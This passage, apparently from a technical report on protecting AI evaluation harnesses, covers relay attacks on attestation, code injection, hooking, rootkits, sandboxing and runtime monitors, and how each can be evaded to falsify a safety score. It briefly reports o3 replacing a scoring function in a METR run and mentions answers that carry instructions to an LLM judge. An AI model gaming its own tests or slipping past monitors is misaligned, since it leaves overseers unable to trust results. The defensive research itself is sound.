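So far, we have assumed that the quote comes from the machine that runs the test. Now suppose the host owns two servers. Server G passes every check, and server M runs the altered scorer.

1. The evaluator connects to M and sends a nonce.
2. M forwards the nonce to G.
3. G's TPM signs a quote containing the nonce and G's genuine measurements.
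4. M passes the quote back to the evaluator, who finds nothing wrong with it.
5. The evaluator sends the 500 questions to M, and M reports 20 harmful answers instead of 40.

This is a *relay attack*. Bryan Parno described it in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (2008) and called it the cuckoo attack. In his version, malware on someone's computer forwards the attestation request to a TPM that the attacker controls on another machine. A cloud company could do this more easily, since it already owns many untampered machines.

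*PRA-TLS* (2026), a design for attesting applications with a TPM, lists relay attacks separately from replay and forgery. A nonce prevents replay, because an old quote contains the wrong nonce, and a signature prevents forgery. In a relay attack, the quote is new and genuine but describes another machine.

One of Parno's remedies was to print a code for the TPM's key on the outside of the computer, so the user could scan it and recognise the right chip. This works for someone standing next to the machine, but a distant evaluator that had registered G's TPM in advance could still send the questions to M, because the quote would come from the TPM it expected.

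A relay can also expose secret test items. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) considers an attacker who reads a client's request at the wrong endpoint while the genuine service still performs the computation. In the running example, the host could copy all 500 questions from M and let G produce a genuine score, and nothing would look wrong until the questions turned up in training data.

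The general remedy is *channel binding*, which ties the evidence to the encrypted connection that will carry the questions. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) proposed this for TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, and noted an earlier TPM design that put a fingerprint of the connection's key into the attestation. If M presents G's evidence, the evaluator should find that it identifies a key M does not have. The method fails if M obtains that key.

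### The 2026 attacks on attested TLS

In July 2026, press reports suggested that confidential computing, which uses hardware-isolated environments to protect running programs, had a fundamental flaw in its core trust mechanism. The reports were based on *Intra-handshake.fail*, a paper by Muhammad Usama Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet accepted at the ESORICS 2026 security conference. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) give a longer account in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, an IETF working document that is not a standard.

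SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) conflates diversion attacks with relay attacks. In a *diversion attack*, the client connects to a different server than the one it intended to reach. A companion study, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), found this attack in protocols that replace the server's usual certificate with attestation evidence, which describes the software but not whose server it is. The ESORICS paper starts from a version with that problem fixed and finds that relay attacks are still possible.

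The reason lies in how TLS sets up a connection. The client and server begin with a *handshake*, in which they exchange public values and compute a shared secret. From this secret they derive temporary keys to protect the rest of the handshake, and then the application keys that encrypt the data, here the 500 questions. The server also signs part of the handshake with a private key to prove its identity. *Intra-handshake attestation* sends the evidence during the handshake, before the application keys exist.

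The researchers modelled seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the TLS connection. Four used a single value: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, an early value derived from the handshake, or the server's public key. The other three combined these values. The researchers checked each design with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found that none of the seven prevented relay attacks.

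If the evidence contains only a nonce, M can forward that evidence as in the example above. Including a public key makes this attack harder, because M also needs the matching private key from G. In slides from July, Sardar (2026) notes that this protection disappears if anyone besides the attested program has the private key, for instance if someone else supplied it when the program started.

The affected products included Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, and Cocos AI, a platform for running AI workloads in protected virtual machines. The security firm Trail of Bits had already reviewed Meta's system without finding the attack. That review did not use formal methods such as ProVerif, according to *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026). Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* acknowledges the problem.

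### Proposed remedies

Sardar and colleagues want developers to move attestation to after the handshake, when both ends can compute an *exporter*, a value derived from their connection's secrets. The server puts the exporter into its evidence, and the client checks that it matches its own. In the example, the evaluator shares one connection with M, and M shares another with G. G's evidence contains the exporter of the second connection, so it fails the evaluator's check. A stolen private key doesn't help M, because the two connections have different shared secrets.

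The researchers also propose a change inside the handshake that ties the evidence to the handshake keys but not to the application keys. Privasys, another affected vendor, archived its older code in September 2026 and switched to attestation after the handshake. According to the researchers' analysis that month, both Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable.

The earlier design still has supporters. Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) published a new version of their IETF draft, *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, in August. Sardar and colleagues say it keeps attestation inside the handshake and adds a later round for repeat checks. They accept that the later round may stop relays, but see no reason to keep the handshake attestation if it does. Sardar is not neutral, since he co-wrote a competing draft, but his group has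 a peer-reviewed paper and has published its ProVerif models so that others can run them.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, suggests a different order. The client first attests the protected environment, then releases a secret to it, and both sides build the connection from that secret. This order avoids the timing problem, but an attacker who can extract a TLS key from the protected environment could probably extract the secret too. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells software based on this pattern.

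*TEE Anchor* (2026) would add proof that the machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation where physical attacks are infeasible. That could reassure a cloud customer who fears a third party, but it helps an evaluator much less, because the evaluator already knows that the machine belongs to the host and is worried about the host itself.

### How severe is the flaw?

The main entry for the relay flaw, CVE-2026-33697, concerns Cocos AI and has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues point out that Heartbleed, a notorious 2014 flaw in a widely used TLS library, had the same score. Heartbleed let anyone on the internet read parts of a vulnerable server's memory, whereas OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists the relay attack as highly complex and requiring local access and some existing privileges. The US government's entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, explains that the attacker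 must first extract the TLS private key, either through physical access to the server or through a side-channel or similar attack on the processor. Van Lare argues that the research broke one way of building a connection and left the hardware and remote attestation intact.

The researchers' list of 14 published entries, some with scores above 9, also needs careful reading. Three entries describe the same Cocos AI flaw in different databases. One of the 9.1 scores is for a coding mistake that could let a verifier accept evidence with an empty binding field. The highest score, between 9 and 10, is for security policies that failed to detect some substituted software images. This flaw matters a great deal for detecting altered code, but it is a different problem from the relay.

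For an evaluator, though, the conditions that lower the score offer little protection. A score for general use is lower when an attack requires physical access to the server, but the host already has that access. Extracting a key from a protected environment still takes skill, but on an ordinary server with only a TPM, an administrator can usually read the TLS key directly from memory.

Even an exporter may fail on such a server, because the TPM signs whatever nonce the software on G supplies, and G's administrator can supply the exporter from the evaluator's connection to M. The check works only if the measured software on G prevents the administrator from doing this.

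## Code injection, system-call hooking and programs that check themselves

A program can start from the files the evaluator approved and still behave differently, because the machine runs a copy in memory, which is linked with other code at start-up and depends on the kernel for everything it reads. *Code injection* makes a running program execute code that was not part of it. *Hooking* intercepts a function or system call to run other code or change the result. Either could reduce the count in the 500-question test from 40 to 20 while every file in the harness still matches the manifest.

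### Changing a program without changing its files

Most programs get some of their code from shared libraries. When a program starts, the dynamic linker finds the libraries it needs and connects each function call to the library that supplies the function. An environment variable can tell the linker to load an extra library first. If two libraries supply a function with the same name, the program normally uses the version that loaded first. Developers use this feature to test fixes or trace faults. In alteration B, the extra library supplies its own routine for comparing text, and the genuine scorer calls it. Whoever starts the harness can load the extra library without administrator rights.

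Replacing a function inside a running interpreter can take even less privilege. In Python, a function's name refers to an object in memory, and any code in the same process can make the name refer to a different object. Testing tools routinely do this, for instance to replace a slow component with a dummy. An attacker only has to get some code into the process, through a plug-in, an imported package or a data file in a format that can carry instructions. This is alteration C when a person does it and E when the model does, as o3 did in the METR run described earlier. Checking the interpreter's machine code does not reveal the replacement, because it changes only the process's data, which also changes constantly in normal use.

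Operating systems also let one process pause another and rewrite its memory, which is how debuggers work. Linux traditionally allows this between processes that run under the same account, though many distributions now restrict it further. An administrator can do it to almost any process. If someone overwrites the scorer's machine code this way (alteration C), the code in memory no longer matches the file on disk. *Hypervisor Support for Identifying Covertly Executing Binaries*, by Litty, Lagar-Cavilla and Lie, describes Patagonix, a system that looks for this kind of mismatch. Patagonix works from the hypervisor and inspects code as it executes, so leaving the disk files intact doesn't hide an injection. Changes to data are harder to find because the machine code still matches the file. For example, someone could raise the threshold for "harmful" if the scorer keeps it as a number in memory.

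Alteration D changes the kernel, which keeps a table of the functions that handle each system call. Someone who controls the kernel can redirect an entry in this table so that extra code edits the result before the program receives it. Intruders do this with *rootkits*, software that preserves their access and hides their presence. Seshadri, Luk and colleagues point out in *Pioneer* that a rootkit is easy to find if it only replaces ordinary programs, such as the one that lists files, because an unaltered kernel can check those programs. A rootkit in the kernel is harder to find. Some kernel rootkits change only the copy of the kernel in memory and disappear at the next restart, so the boot record never shows them.

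Programs usually make system calls through library functions, so an inserted library can return the same edited file of answers. Reading a false file therefore doesn't prove that someone modified the kernel.

| Route | Privilege needed | Alteration | Trace | What can see the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library inserted at start-up | Control over how the harness starts | B | An extra library in the process's memory | IMA, or a comparison of loaded libraries with the manifest |
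| Function replaced in the interpreter | Any code inside the harness's process | C, or E if the model does it | Changed data in memory, and perhaps the file that carried the code | IMA for that file; a second scoring of the saved answers in a clean process |
| Memory changed through a debugging interface | The same account, or an administrator's | C, or E if the model does it | Changed machine code, and a log entry if the kernel records debugging | A comparison of code in memory with the file, though not for changed data |
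| System-call answers altered in the kernel | Control of the kernel or hypervisor | D | Changed kernel memory | Inspection from beneath the kernel or from separate hardware |

On an ordinary server, the checks in the first three rows rely on the kernel for the list of loaded libraries, the IMA log and the contents of memory. They work against a careless colleague or an intruder with an ordinary account, but they can all fail together if the host has modified the kernel. The next section covers monitors that look for these traces.

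### Why software cannot certify itself on a hostile kernel

An evaluator might build the checks into the harness. At start-up, the harness could hash its own files, list its libraries, look for a debugger and refuse to run if it finds a problem.

To see why this doesn't work against the host, think of the checking program as a function. It starts in state s₀ and receives replies a₁, a₂, …, aₜ from the kernel, so its state after t replies is

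sₜ = F(s₀, a₁, a₂, …, aₜ)

Suppose everything on one machine is genuine, while on another the host has altered the scorer. When the checking program on the second machine reads the scorer's file, the kernel returns a saved copy of the original. The program gets the same replies on both machines, so sₜ is the same and it reports "unaltered" on both. A more elaborate check only changes F, and the argument holds for any F.

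It rests on four premises.

- **The kernel controls every input.** Files, network messages and lists of running processes all arrive through system calls. Clocks are a partial exception, because programs often read the time without a system call. But they do so using data that the kernel has placed in memory and a processor counter that the kernel can block and a hypervisor can shift.
- **The kernel can produce the reply an honest machine would give.** For a file, this only takes a copy of the original.
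- **The program has no secrets from the kernel.** The kernel can read the program's memory, including any key it uses to sign its results.
- **The evaluator sees only what the program sends.** If the evaluator has independent information about the machine, the two cases may no longer look alike.

The host may not need to deceive the check, because the program sends its result through the kernel, which can change "altered" to "unaltered" before the result leaves the machine. Signing the result doesn't prevent this if the kernel can read the signing key.

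False replies have to be consistent. If the harness keeps the model's answers in memory and later compares them with the file that the scorer reads, a kernel that edits only the file will cause a mismatch. The host also has to change the copy in memory, or else edit the answers before the harness receives them. Cross-checks are worth including because an intruder with a ready-made rootkit may miss one of these places, but a host that has read the harness's source code knows which cross-checks to expect.

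The argument doesn't apply when one of its premises fails. Confidential virtual machines, which a later section covers, use hardware to keep the host's kernel out of the program's memory. In other cases, the person or model making the alteration doesn't control the kernel. An evaluator can also time the replies with its own clock, which the host cannot change.

### Programs that checksum their own memory

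A program can read its own code directly from memory, without requesting a file from the kernel. Software companies have long used this against people who modify copy-protected programs. A protected program contains small routines that each compute a checksum, a short value derived from the bytes of a section of code. The sections overlap, so an attacker who disables one routine changes the bytes that another one checks. A large program can contain hundreds of these routines.

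Self-checksumming assumes that the bytes a program reads are the bytes the processor executes, but a hostile kernel can make them differ. Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji (2005), in *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance*, write the assumption as D(x) = I(x), where D(x) is what the program gets when it reads memory address x as data and I(x) is what the processor gets when it fetches an instruction from x.

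Programs use *virtual addresses*, which the processor translates into physical memory addresses using tables that the kernel maintains. Many processors translate addresses separately for instructions and data. On these processors, the kernel can make one virtual address lead to the altered scorer when the processor executes it and to the genuine scorer when a checksum routine reads it, so the checksum is correct even though the altered code is running.

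Wurster and colleagues built this attack for the UltraSparc processor and also tested a version for 32-bit x86 chips. The program ran at close to full speed because the processor did the redirection itself. The attacker didn't need to find or understand the checksum routines, and the same kernel modification worked on any program protected this way. In their first paper, they judged the attack impractical on PowerPC, AMD64 (the 64-bit x86 design that most servers now use) and ARM processors. *Hardware-assisted circumvention of self-hashing software tamper resistance* (van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster, 2005), published the same year, presented a more general version that covers all three.

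Wurster and colleagues found no alternative that resisted the attack and was also as easy to add, as fast and as portable. Programs that check intermediate results of their calculations, or that keep moving and re-encrypting their code, appear to resist it, but these methods are hard to add to existing software or slow it down a lot.

### Using the evaluator's clock

A host can cheat and still compute the right checksum, so timed attestation is designed to make cheating measurably slower. Kennell and Jamieson proposed an early version, called Genuinity, in *Establishing the Genuinity of Remote Computer Systems* (2003). SWATT (2004) applied the idea to small embedded devices, and Pioneer (2005) applied it to an ordinary PC processor.

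SWATT's checksum reads the device's memory in an unpredictable order set by the verifier's challenge. An attacker who has altered part of the memory can keep a copy of the original bytes elsewhere, but the checksum code then has to test whether each address falls in the altered part before reading it, which adds a little time to every read. Reading n locations at random until every one has come up takes roughly n ln n reads, or about 159,000 for a device with 16,384 bytes of program memory, so the small delays add up to one the verifier can measure.

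Pioneer uses a small program, the verification function, to check a larger program and then start it. The evaluator would act as the verifier.

1. The evaluator notes the time t₁ and sends a nonce.
2. The verification function on the host's machine computes a checksum from the nonce, its own instructions and parts of the processor's state, such as the address it is running from. It also turns off interrupts, the signals that would let other software take over the processor.
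3. The machine returns the checksum and the evaluator notes the time t₂. It rejects the machine if the checksum is wrong or if t₂ − t₁ exceeds a limit Δt.
4. The verification function, which the evaluator now trusts, hashes the larger program together with the nonce and returns the result.
5. If the hash is right, the evaluator knows which program comes next. The verification function starts that program with interrupts still off.

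The limit has to allow for network delay, and an attacker might gain time by having a faster connection or by loading data into the processor's cache in advance. Seshadri and colleagues calculated how long the checksum must run to outweigh this. If the processor runs at c cycles per second, the attacker can gain at most *a* seconds, and cheating costs *o* extra cycles per round, the number of rounds n must satisfy

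n > c·a / o

In their test, *c* was 2.8 billion, *a* was 0.2516 milliseconds and *o* was 0.6 cycles, which gives about 1.17 million rounds. They rounded this up to 1.25 million and doubled it to 2.5 million to reduce false alarms.

The whole computation took about 49 milliseconds, and cheating added about half a millisecond. Seshadri and colleagues ran genuine and altered code on a local network for two hours at each of two locations. The altered code missed the time limit every time, but at the second location, 5 of the 60 genuine responses also arrived too late. The researchers say better estimates of the network delay should prevent these errors.

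They then used Pioneer to protect a program that repeatedly hashes the running kernel. The program detected every publicly known rootkit for the Linux 2.6 kernel, including those that change only the kernel's copy in memory.

### The case against timed attestation

Genuinity, the first of these programs to be attacked, included side effects of the computation in its checksum, such as counts of executed instructions. Its designers thought an attacker could not simulate these quickly. They set the time limit at 35 percent above the genuine running time because their best simulator took that long. In *Side effects are not sufficient to authenticate software*, Shankar, Chew and Tygar (2004) added a small amount of code to the genuine checksum program and corrected the few values it changed, so they did not have to simulate the whole machine. Their version gave the right checksum in 6.38 seconds,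 about 35 percent longer than the original's 4.71.

That result is exactly at the limit. Genuinity's designers had declined to share their code, so Shankar and colleagues reconstructed it from the published description and used a newer processor. With different compiler settings, the attack was 42 percent slower and would have failed. But none of the side effects in the checksum depended directly on clock speed, so an attacker could make up the difference with a faster chip of the same type. Genuinity's designers disputed the criticism in a later technical report.

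Shankar and colleagues also describe a *proxy attack*, which relays the challenge to a genuine machine. They imagine a company that charges people who cheat at online games $2 a month for this service. A test that lasts several seconds doesn't detect the extra network delay. They conclude that practical remote authentication needs trusted hardware.

They judged SWATT more favorably, and said it gives a very high-probability guarantee for wired devices with predictable memory contents. SWATT avoids proxy attacks by requiring that the device can communicate only with the verifier. Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) later attacked it even in that setting, using ordinary wireless sensors. One of their two general attacks is a rootkit that chains together fragments of the genuine code. The other compresses the genuine code to make room for malicious code. They also broke SWATT and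 a related family of schemes with more specific attacks. Two of SWATT's designers, Adrian Perrig and Leendert van Doorn, published a refutation in 2010.

Seshadri and colleagues acknowledged that a version of the attack by Wurster and colleagues, which separates the code a processor reads from the code it executes, would work against their implementation of Pioneer. As a defense, they suggested using so many different addresses for the same code that the processor could not keep the false translations ready. Pioneer also depends on its code being the fastest possible for its task, since a faster version would give an attacker spare time. The researchers had no proof that it was the fastest, and in tests they found places where extra instructions added no time.

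A hypervisor causes a different problem. Pioneer's verification function takes control of the processor at the highest privilege level its design accounts for, but a hypervisor runs beneath that level. *Pioneer and Virtualization* (2005), a blog post published the month the paper was presented, argues that Pioneer's designers dismissed this threat on unfounded assumptions, and calls VMware's existing product proof that the system was vulnerable. Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi, in *Conqueror*, a later timed scheme for ordinary PCs, also list hypervisors among the attackers Pioneer ignores.

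In 2013 Frederik Armknecht and colleagues published a general formal model of software attestation and derived conditions under which a scheme would be provably secure. Another formal analysis, of SWATT and two later schemes, found four potential vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. Security proofs of this kind hold only under their stated conditions, which usually include exact knowledge of the hardware and a device that cannot get help during the test. Research continues for embedded devices, where those conditions are easier to meet. For example, *RealSWATT*, by Surminski, Niesler and colleagues, presents a scheme for devices that must respond within strict time limits, such as factory and medical equipment.

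### Could timing work for a distant server?

Variable network delay is not the main obstacle, because the evaluator could compensate by asking for a longer computation. If the delay between the evaluator and the host varied by 20 milliseconds and Pioneer's other numbers stayed the same, the formula would give about 93 million rounds, which would take under two seconds.

However, a longer computation does not help if the processor is faster than the evaluator believes. In Pioneer's test, cheating slowed the checksum by only about 1.1 percent. That percentage stays the same however many rounds the evaluator requests, so a chip running 2 percent faster than expected would hide the slowdown completely. Modern server processors vary their clock speed by much more than this as load and temperature change, and the host controls the settings.

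Making the computation longer doesn't help against a proxy either. Relaying the challenge to an untampered machine in the same building adds one fixed delay, often well under a millisecond, whether the computation takes 50 milliseconds or a minute. A time limit loose enough to allow for internet delays will also allow for the relay. Seshadri and colleagues suggest connecting the two machines directly by cable or configuring the network so that the tested machine can reach only the verifier. A direct cable is impractical for an evaluator on another continent, and the host would control the network configuration.

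Pioneer's other assumptions don't fit a modern server either. The machine must have a single processor that runs one stream of instructions, while servers have dozens of cores. The design also depends on the attacker not modifying the hardware or firmware. The protected program must be self-contained and run with interrupts off, whereas a harness has to exchange network messages with a model for hours. Seshadri and colleagues considered having a TPM send the challenge and time the response locally, which would remove the network delay. The TPMs of the time could not do this, and the evaluator would be relying on trusted hardware again.

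Timed attestation is a poor choice for an evaluator who distrusts the host of a remote server, because a correct checksum that arrived on time would show at most that some machine the host could reach had computed it from genuine code. The method makes more sense for a simple device connected directly to the evaluator by cable.

### Keeping the scorer away from the model

The model under test usually has much less power than the host. Wurster and colleagues distinguish the *hostile host* problem, where an attacker controls the machine an application runs on, from the *hostile client* problem, where the machine is trustworthy but the application is not. They consider the second easier and mention sandboxing as one solution. A host that alters the harness is a hostile host problem, while a model that tampers with its own test is normally a hostile client problem.

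The argument against self-certification doesn't apply to the model here, because the model doesn't control the kernel beneath the scorer. An untampered kernel can stop the model's programs from reading or changing the scorer's memory and files. This only works if the evaluator, or a host it trusts for this purpose, sets up the test so that the model can't reach the scorer or the log. Suppose some of the 500 questions let the model run code. A sound arrangement would work like this.

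1. The model's code runs in a sandbox with its own files and no route to the scorer, the expected answers or the log.
2. The harness runs outside the sandbox. It sends in the model's commands and records each command and reply itself.
3. When the model finishes, the harness stops every process in the sandbox and copies out only the files it needs for scoring.
4. The scorer starts in a new process from a clean copy and treats those files as plain data.

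The model can then rewrite anything inside the sandbox, but if it has given 40 harmful answers, the harness has already recorded them and the scorer will count all 40. Atinafu and Cohen's experiment, described earlier, supports this approach.

The second step is easy to get wrong. A harness may collect its list of the model's actions from a file inside the sandbox, because the tools write it there. If the model can edit that file, it can falsify the record before the harness copies it to the log outside. Any monitoring program inside the sandbox has the same weakness. If the sandbox is a virtual machine and the model has administrator rights in it, the model controls that machine's kernel. Software inside the machine then can't reliably certify itself, for the same reason that it can't on an untrusted host. The harness should shut the virtual machine down and read its disk from outside.

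Coding tasks are harder, because the scorer often has to run what the model wrote. If the scorer imports the model's program into its own process, that program can replace the scorer's functions, as described at the start of this section. Running the program in a separate sandbox is safer, because the scorer can send it an input and compare the output with an expected answer that never enters the sandbox. But some tests check the program's internal parts and have to run alongside it. For these, the scorer usually relies on a report that the model's code may be able to influence, as with SWE-bench.

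Data alone can influence a scorer. Some file formats for Python objects can execute code when a program opens them, so answers should be exported in a simpler format such as text. Text can also be a risk when a second language model judges the answers. An answer could include an instruction to mark it harmless, and the judge might comply even though the scorer's code and memory are unaltered.

The sandbox can also fail. *Containers*, a common and lightweight type of sandbox, share the kernel of the machine they run on. A model that exploits a bug in that kernel could gain the host's powers and make any of alterations A to D. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the model would have to get through the hypervisor as well. Configuration mistakes are an easier way out, such as a password left in the sandbox, a folder shared with the scorer, or network access to the server that stores the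 logs.

Separation also doesn't prevent cheating that leaves the scorer unmodified, such as copying expected answers left in the sandbox. It doesn't restrict the host either, which controls the kernel that both the sandbox and the scorer run on.

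## Monitoring the harness while it runs

A runtime monitor can detect tampering that happens after the harness starts, which load-time checks miss. It is reliable only against attackers with less privilege than the monitor, because anyone with equal or greater privilege can usually switch it off or change what it reads. Its value therefore depends largely on whether it runs inside the harness's process, in the kernel, in the hypervisor or on separate hardware.

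The table shows what a monitor in each position can catch in the 500-question test, provided nobody has interfered with the monitor.

| Position | (B) Inserted library | (C) Code changed in memory | (D) False answers from the kernel | (E) Change by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the process | Yes, if it lists loaded libraries | Sometimes | No | Sometimes, if the model's code reaches the process |
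| Kernel | Yes, when the process loads the file | Use of a debugging interface, but not a function replaced from within | Changes to the kernel's own code, but not every permitted hook | Attempts to open the scorer's files or memory |
| Hypervisor | Yes, with effort | Changed machine code, and rarely changed Python objects | Yes, for changed kernel code and tables | As for B to D, if the model works inside the virtual machine |
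| Separate hardware (Copilot) | No | No | Yes, if the change lasts until the next check | Only if the model alters the kernel |

The host controls the kernel and the hypervisor, so monitors that run there mostly protect against a careless colleague, an intruder or the model. A kernel monitor can also constrain the host, but only as part of a measured, locked-down system image like the one described earlier.

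### Inside the process

A monitor in the harness's own process can list the loaded libraries, compare functions with the expected ones and record what the interpreter does. Python 3.8 and later support *audit hooks*, functions that the interpreter calls whenever it performs certain sensitive operations, such as importing a module or opening a file. A hook adds one function call per event, which is negligible for a harness that spends most of its time waiting for a model.

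Audit hooks would record an unexpected import, but they usually miss a function replaced in memory, because reassigning an existing name triggers no event. Code running in the process can also change the monitor, so monitoring from inside the process is best for catching accidents, such as a plug-in that replaces part of the scorer.

### In the kernel

A kernel monitor can record the system calls, or requests to the kernel, that every process makes. Linux's audit system writes a log entry whenever a system call matches a rule. A newer method, eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), lets an administrator load small programs into the running kernel. The kernel checks each program for safety, then runs it whenever a chosen event occurs. These programs can attach to Linux Security Modules hooks, which are points in the kernel's code where a security tool can inspect an action and block it.

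For the 500-question test, the evaluator could list what the harness should do in an untampered run: load a known set of libraries, open the 512 files in the manifest and connect to one model endpoint. The monitor would then report an extra library (alteration B), a debugger attaching to the scorer (one form of C) or a process in the model's sandbox trying to open the scorer's file (E).

Monitoring usually adds modest overhead. *eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms* (Kostopoulos and Tsakonas, 2026) reviewed 54 studies and found a median overhead of 2.4 percent of processor use, rising to 10–20 percent for monitors on the kernel's busiest paths. The tools detected attacks with 94 to 99 percent accuracy, but the studies covered problems such as network flooding and container security, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the tools would detect an altered scorer.

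eBPF also adds code that the evaluator has to trust. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) examines known eBPF vulnerabilities and finds that a small set of recurring failures accounts for most of the pattern. The model's sandbox should therefore have no permission to load eBPF programs. An administrator does have that permission, and some eBPF programs can alter the data a process receives, which is another route to alteration D.

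Other tools check the kernel itself. Linux Kernel Runtime Guard (LKRG) is a kernel module. When it loads, it takes keyed hashes of the kernel's code, the kernel's modules and some processor settings. It also keeps its own record of each process's user identity and permissions. It compares the current state with these hashes and records at intervals, on random events and just before a process uses its permissions. If they differ, LKRG can log the event, kill the process or halt the machine.

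*Linux Kernel Runtime Guard (LKRG) 1.0* (Solar Designer, 2025) describes a master's thesis in which LKRG detected eight of nine kernel rootkits when it was running before they were loaded. The one it missed only recorded keystrokes. No other tool in that comparison detected more than two. An older version of LKRG slowed a set of 58 benchmarks by 2.5 percent on average.

These results concern publicly known rootkits, and a host could write its own. Openwall, the project that publishes LKRG, calls it "bypassable by design" but expects that bypassing it will make attacks more complicated or less reliable. Openwall (2018) explained on a mailing list that the main version does not try to stop root unless someone has just gained root access by exploiting the kernel. LKRG 1.0 also accepts hooks that use the kernel's own tracing system and new modules from a legitimate administrator. A host could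 use either to intercept the scorer's file reads. LKRG does not hash the harness's memory, so it also misses most forms of C.

### Gaps in system-call monitoring

Many kernel monitors record system calls, and their records can be wrong or incomplete even when the kernel is sound. One reason is that a system call often gives the kernel an address in the program's memory instead of the data itself. If the monitor reads a file name at that address and the kernel reads it again a moment later, another thread in the program could change the name in between. The log would then show a harmless file while the kernel opens the scorer's file. A monitor can avoid this by recording the event at a security hook, after the kernel has made its own copy of the name and found the file.

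A monitor that watches only ordinary file calls will also miss reads and writes made through io_uring, a fast input and output interface in Linux. A program using io_uring places requests in memory that it shares with the kernel, so it may need only one system call for many operations, or none at all. *uringscope* (2026) describes a tool that reconstructs every request from event points inside the kernel. The tool slows workloads limited by disk or network speed by 0.7 to 9.9 percent. The kernel's developers do not promise to keep those event points stable, so a monitor that relies on them needs testing after each kernel update. If the harness does not use io_uring, turning it off is simpler. The monitor can also miss access to memory-mapped files, because once a program has mapped a file, it can read or change the contents without a system call for each access. The monitor therefore has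 to check permission when the program creates the mapping.

The most serious weakness is that an attacker who controls the kernel can suppress or forge the monitor's output. An administrator may not need an exploit, since root can normally unload an eBPF program. The usual defence is to send events to another machine as they happen, with sequence numbers and a regular signal that the monitor is still running. The evaluator can then treat a gap or a missing signal as a failed run. LKRG, for example, can encrypt kernel messages and send them to a remote server. An attack during the run may still leave a few records from before it succeeded, but a kernel that the host altered before the run can send normal-looking events from the first question.

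### From the hypervisor

A monitor in the hypervisor runs outside the virtual machine's kernel, so an attacker who controls only that kernel cannot switch it off. *Virtual machine introspection* reads the virtual machine's memory and processor registers from the hypervisor. According to *RealmEye* (2026), Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed it in 2003 to detect attacks on the kernel.

The monitor can hash the kernel's code and system-call table, or compare a program's machine code with the file on disk. It can also set breakpoints that pause the virtual machine and transfer control to the hypervisor when something important happens. Occasional memory reads add little overhead, but using breakpoints to watch a structure that changes often can be slow because each one interrupts the machine. *A Low-overhead Kernel Object Monitoring Approach for Virtual Machine Introspection* (2019) aims to reduce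 this overhead.

The main difficulty is the *semantic gap*. Inside an operating system, a program can ask for its process number with one call, as *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025) points out. The hypervisor has only raw bytes. To find the scoring function in a Python harness, it would have to work like this:

1. Locate the kernel's list of processes, using the memory layout of that exact kernel version.
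2. Find the harness in the list and translate its virtual addresses into physical ones.
3. Find the interpreter's internal tables, which depend on the Python version.
4. Follow those tables to the module that contains the scorer, then to the function itself.
5. Decide whether the function's code and the data it uses are what they should be.

An update to the kernel or to Python can break these steps. A hostile kernel can also rearrange its records so that the monitor misreads them.

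Researchers have tried to narrow the gap in several ways. Virtuoso uses automated training, and VMST redirects accesses to kernel data so that the monitor can rebuild the system's state. ShadowContext uses a dummy process in the virtual machine to make system calls for the monitor. This is convenient, but it relies on a kernel that may have been tampered with. VMwatcher compares the output of a tool inside the virtual machine with what the hypervisor finds from outside. This kind of comparison could reveal alteration D by showing that the file on the virtual disk has 40 harmful answers while the scorer received only 20.

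Introspection works well when a model has administrator rights in a sandboxed virtual machine, because the model controls only the kernel inside it. It gives the evaluator little protection from the host, because the host normally runs the hypervisor. Confidential virtual machines, covered in the next section, block ordinary introspection because they are designed to keep the hypervisor out of their memory. *RealmEye* adapts introspection to Arm's version of these machines.

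### On separate hardware

*Copilot* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, 2004) put the monitor on an expansion card with its own processor. The card read the computer's memory without going through the kernel. It hashed the kernel's code, any loaded modules and the system-call table, and compared the results with hashes taken when the kernel was believed to be sound. The card sent its reports over a separate cable to another computer, so an altered kernel could not block them.

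Copilot detected 12 publicly known rootkits, each within 30 seconds. Checking every 30 seconds reduced a web server's throughput by 0.84 percent. The reduction was 3.8 percent when checking every five seconds and 13.5 percent when checking continuously.

The gaps between checks matter more for a test than for an ordinary server. Petroni and colleagues noted that an attacker could alter the kernel and repair it before the next check, but thought this would make a rootkit less useful, since intruders typically return days or weeks later. Tampering with a test may need to last only the few seconds it takes to score 500 saved answers. Petroni and colleagues suggested making the checks unpredictable. If checks come at random moments, on average once every 30 seconds, an alteration that lasts *t* seconds escapes with probability e^(−*t*/30). One that lasts three seconds would escape about 90 percent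 of the time, while one that lasts five minutes would almost certainly be caught.

Copilot could not pause the main processor or read its registers, so it could miss code hidden in the processor's cache. It also covered only one of the kernel's many tables of function addresses. Reading the harness as well would be harder, because Linux keeps kernel memory in place but may move parts of an ordinary program to disk. Many servers now have a unit that translates the memory addresses used by expansion cards. The kernel usually configures this unit, so a hostile kernel may be able to direct a monitoring card's reads to a clean copy.

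Later designs deal with some of these problems. Chevalier, Villatel and colleagues (2018) modified firmware to report its own behaviour to a separate processor, which reduces the semantic gap because the monitor no longer has to infer everything from memory. *A Coprocessor-Based Introspection Framework Via Intel Management Engine*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, uses a processor that Intel already builds into its platforms, so no extra card is necessary. The evaluator would then depend on Intel's firmware and on whoever installed the monitor. Recent work also moves introspection to data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors.

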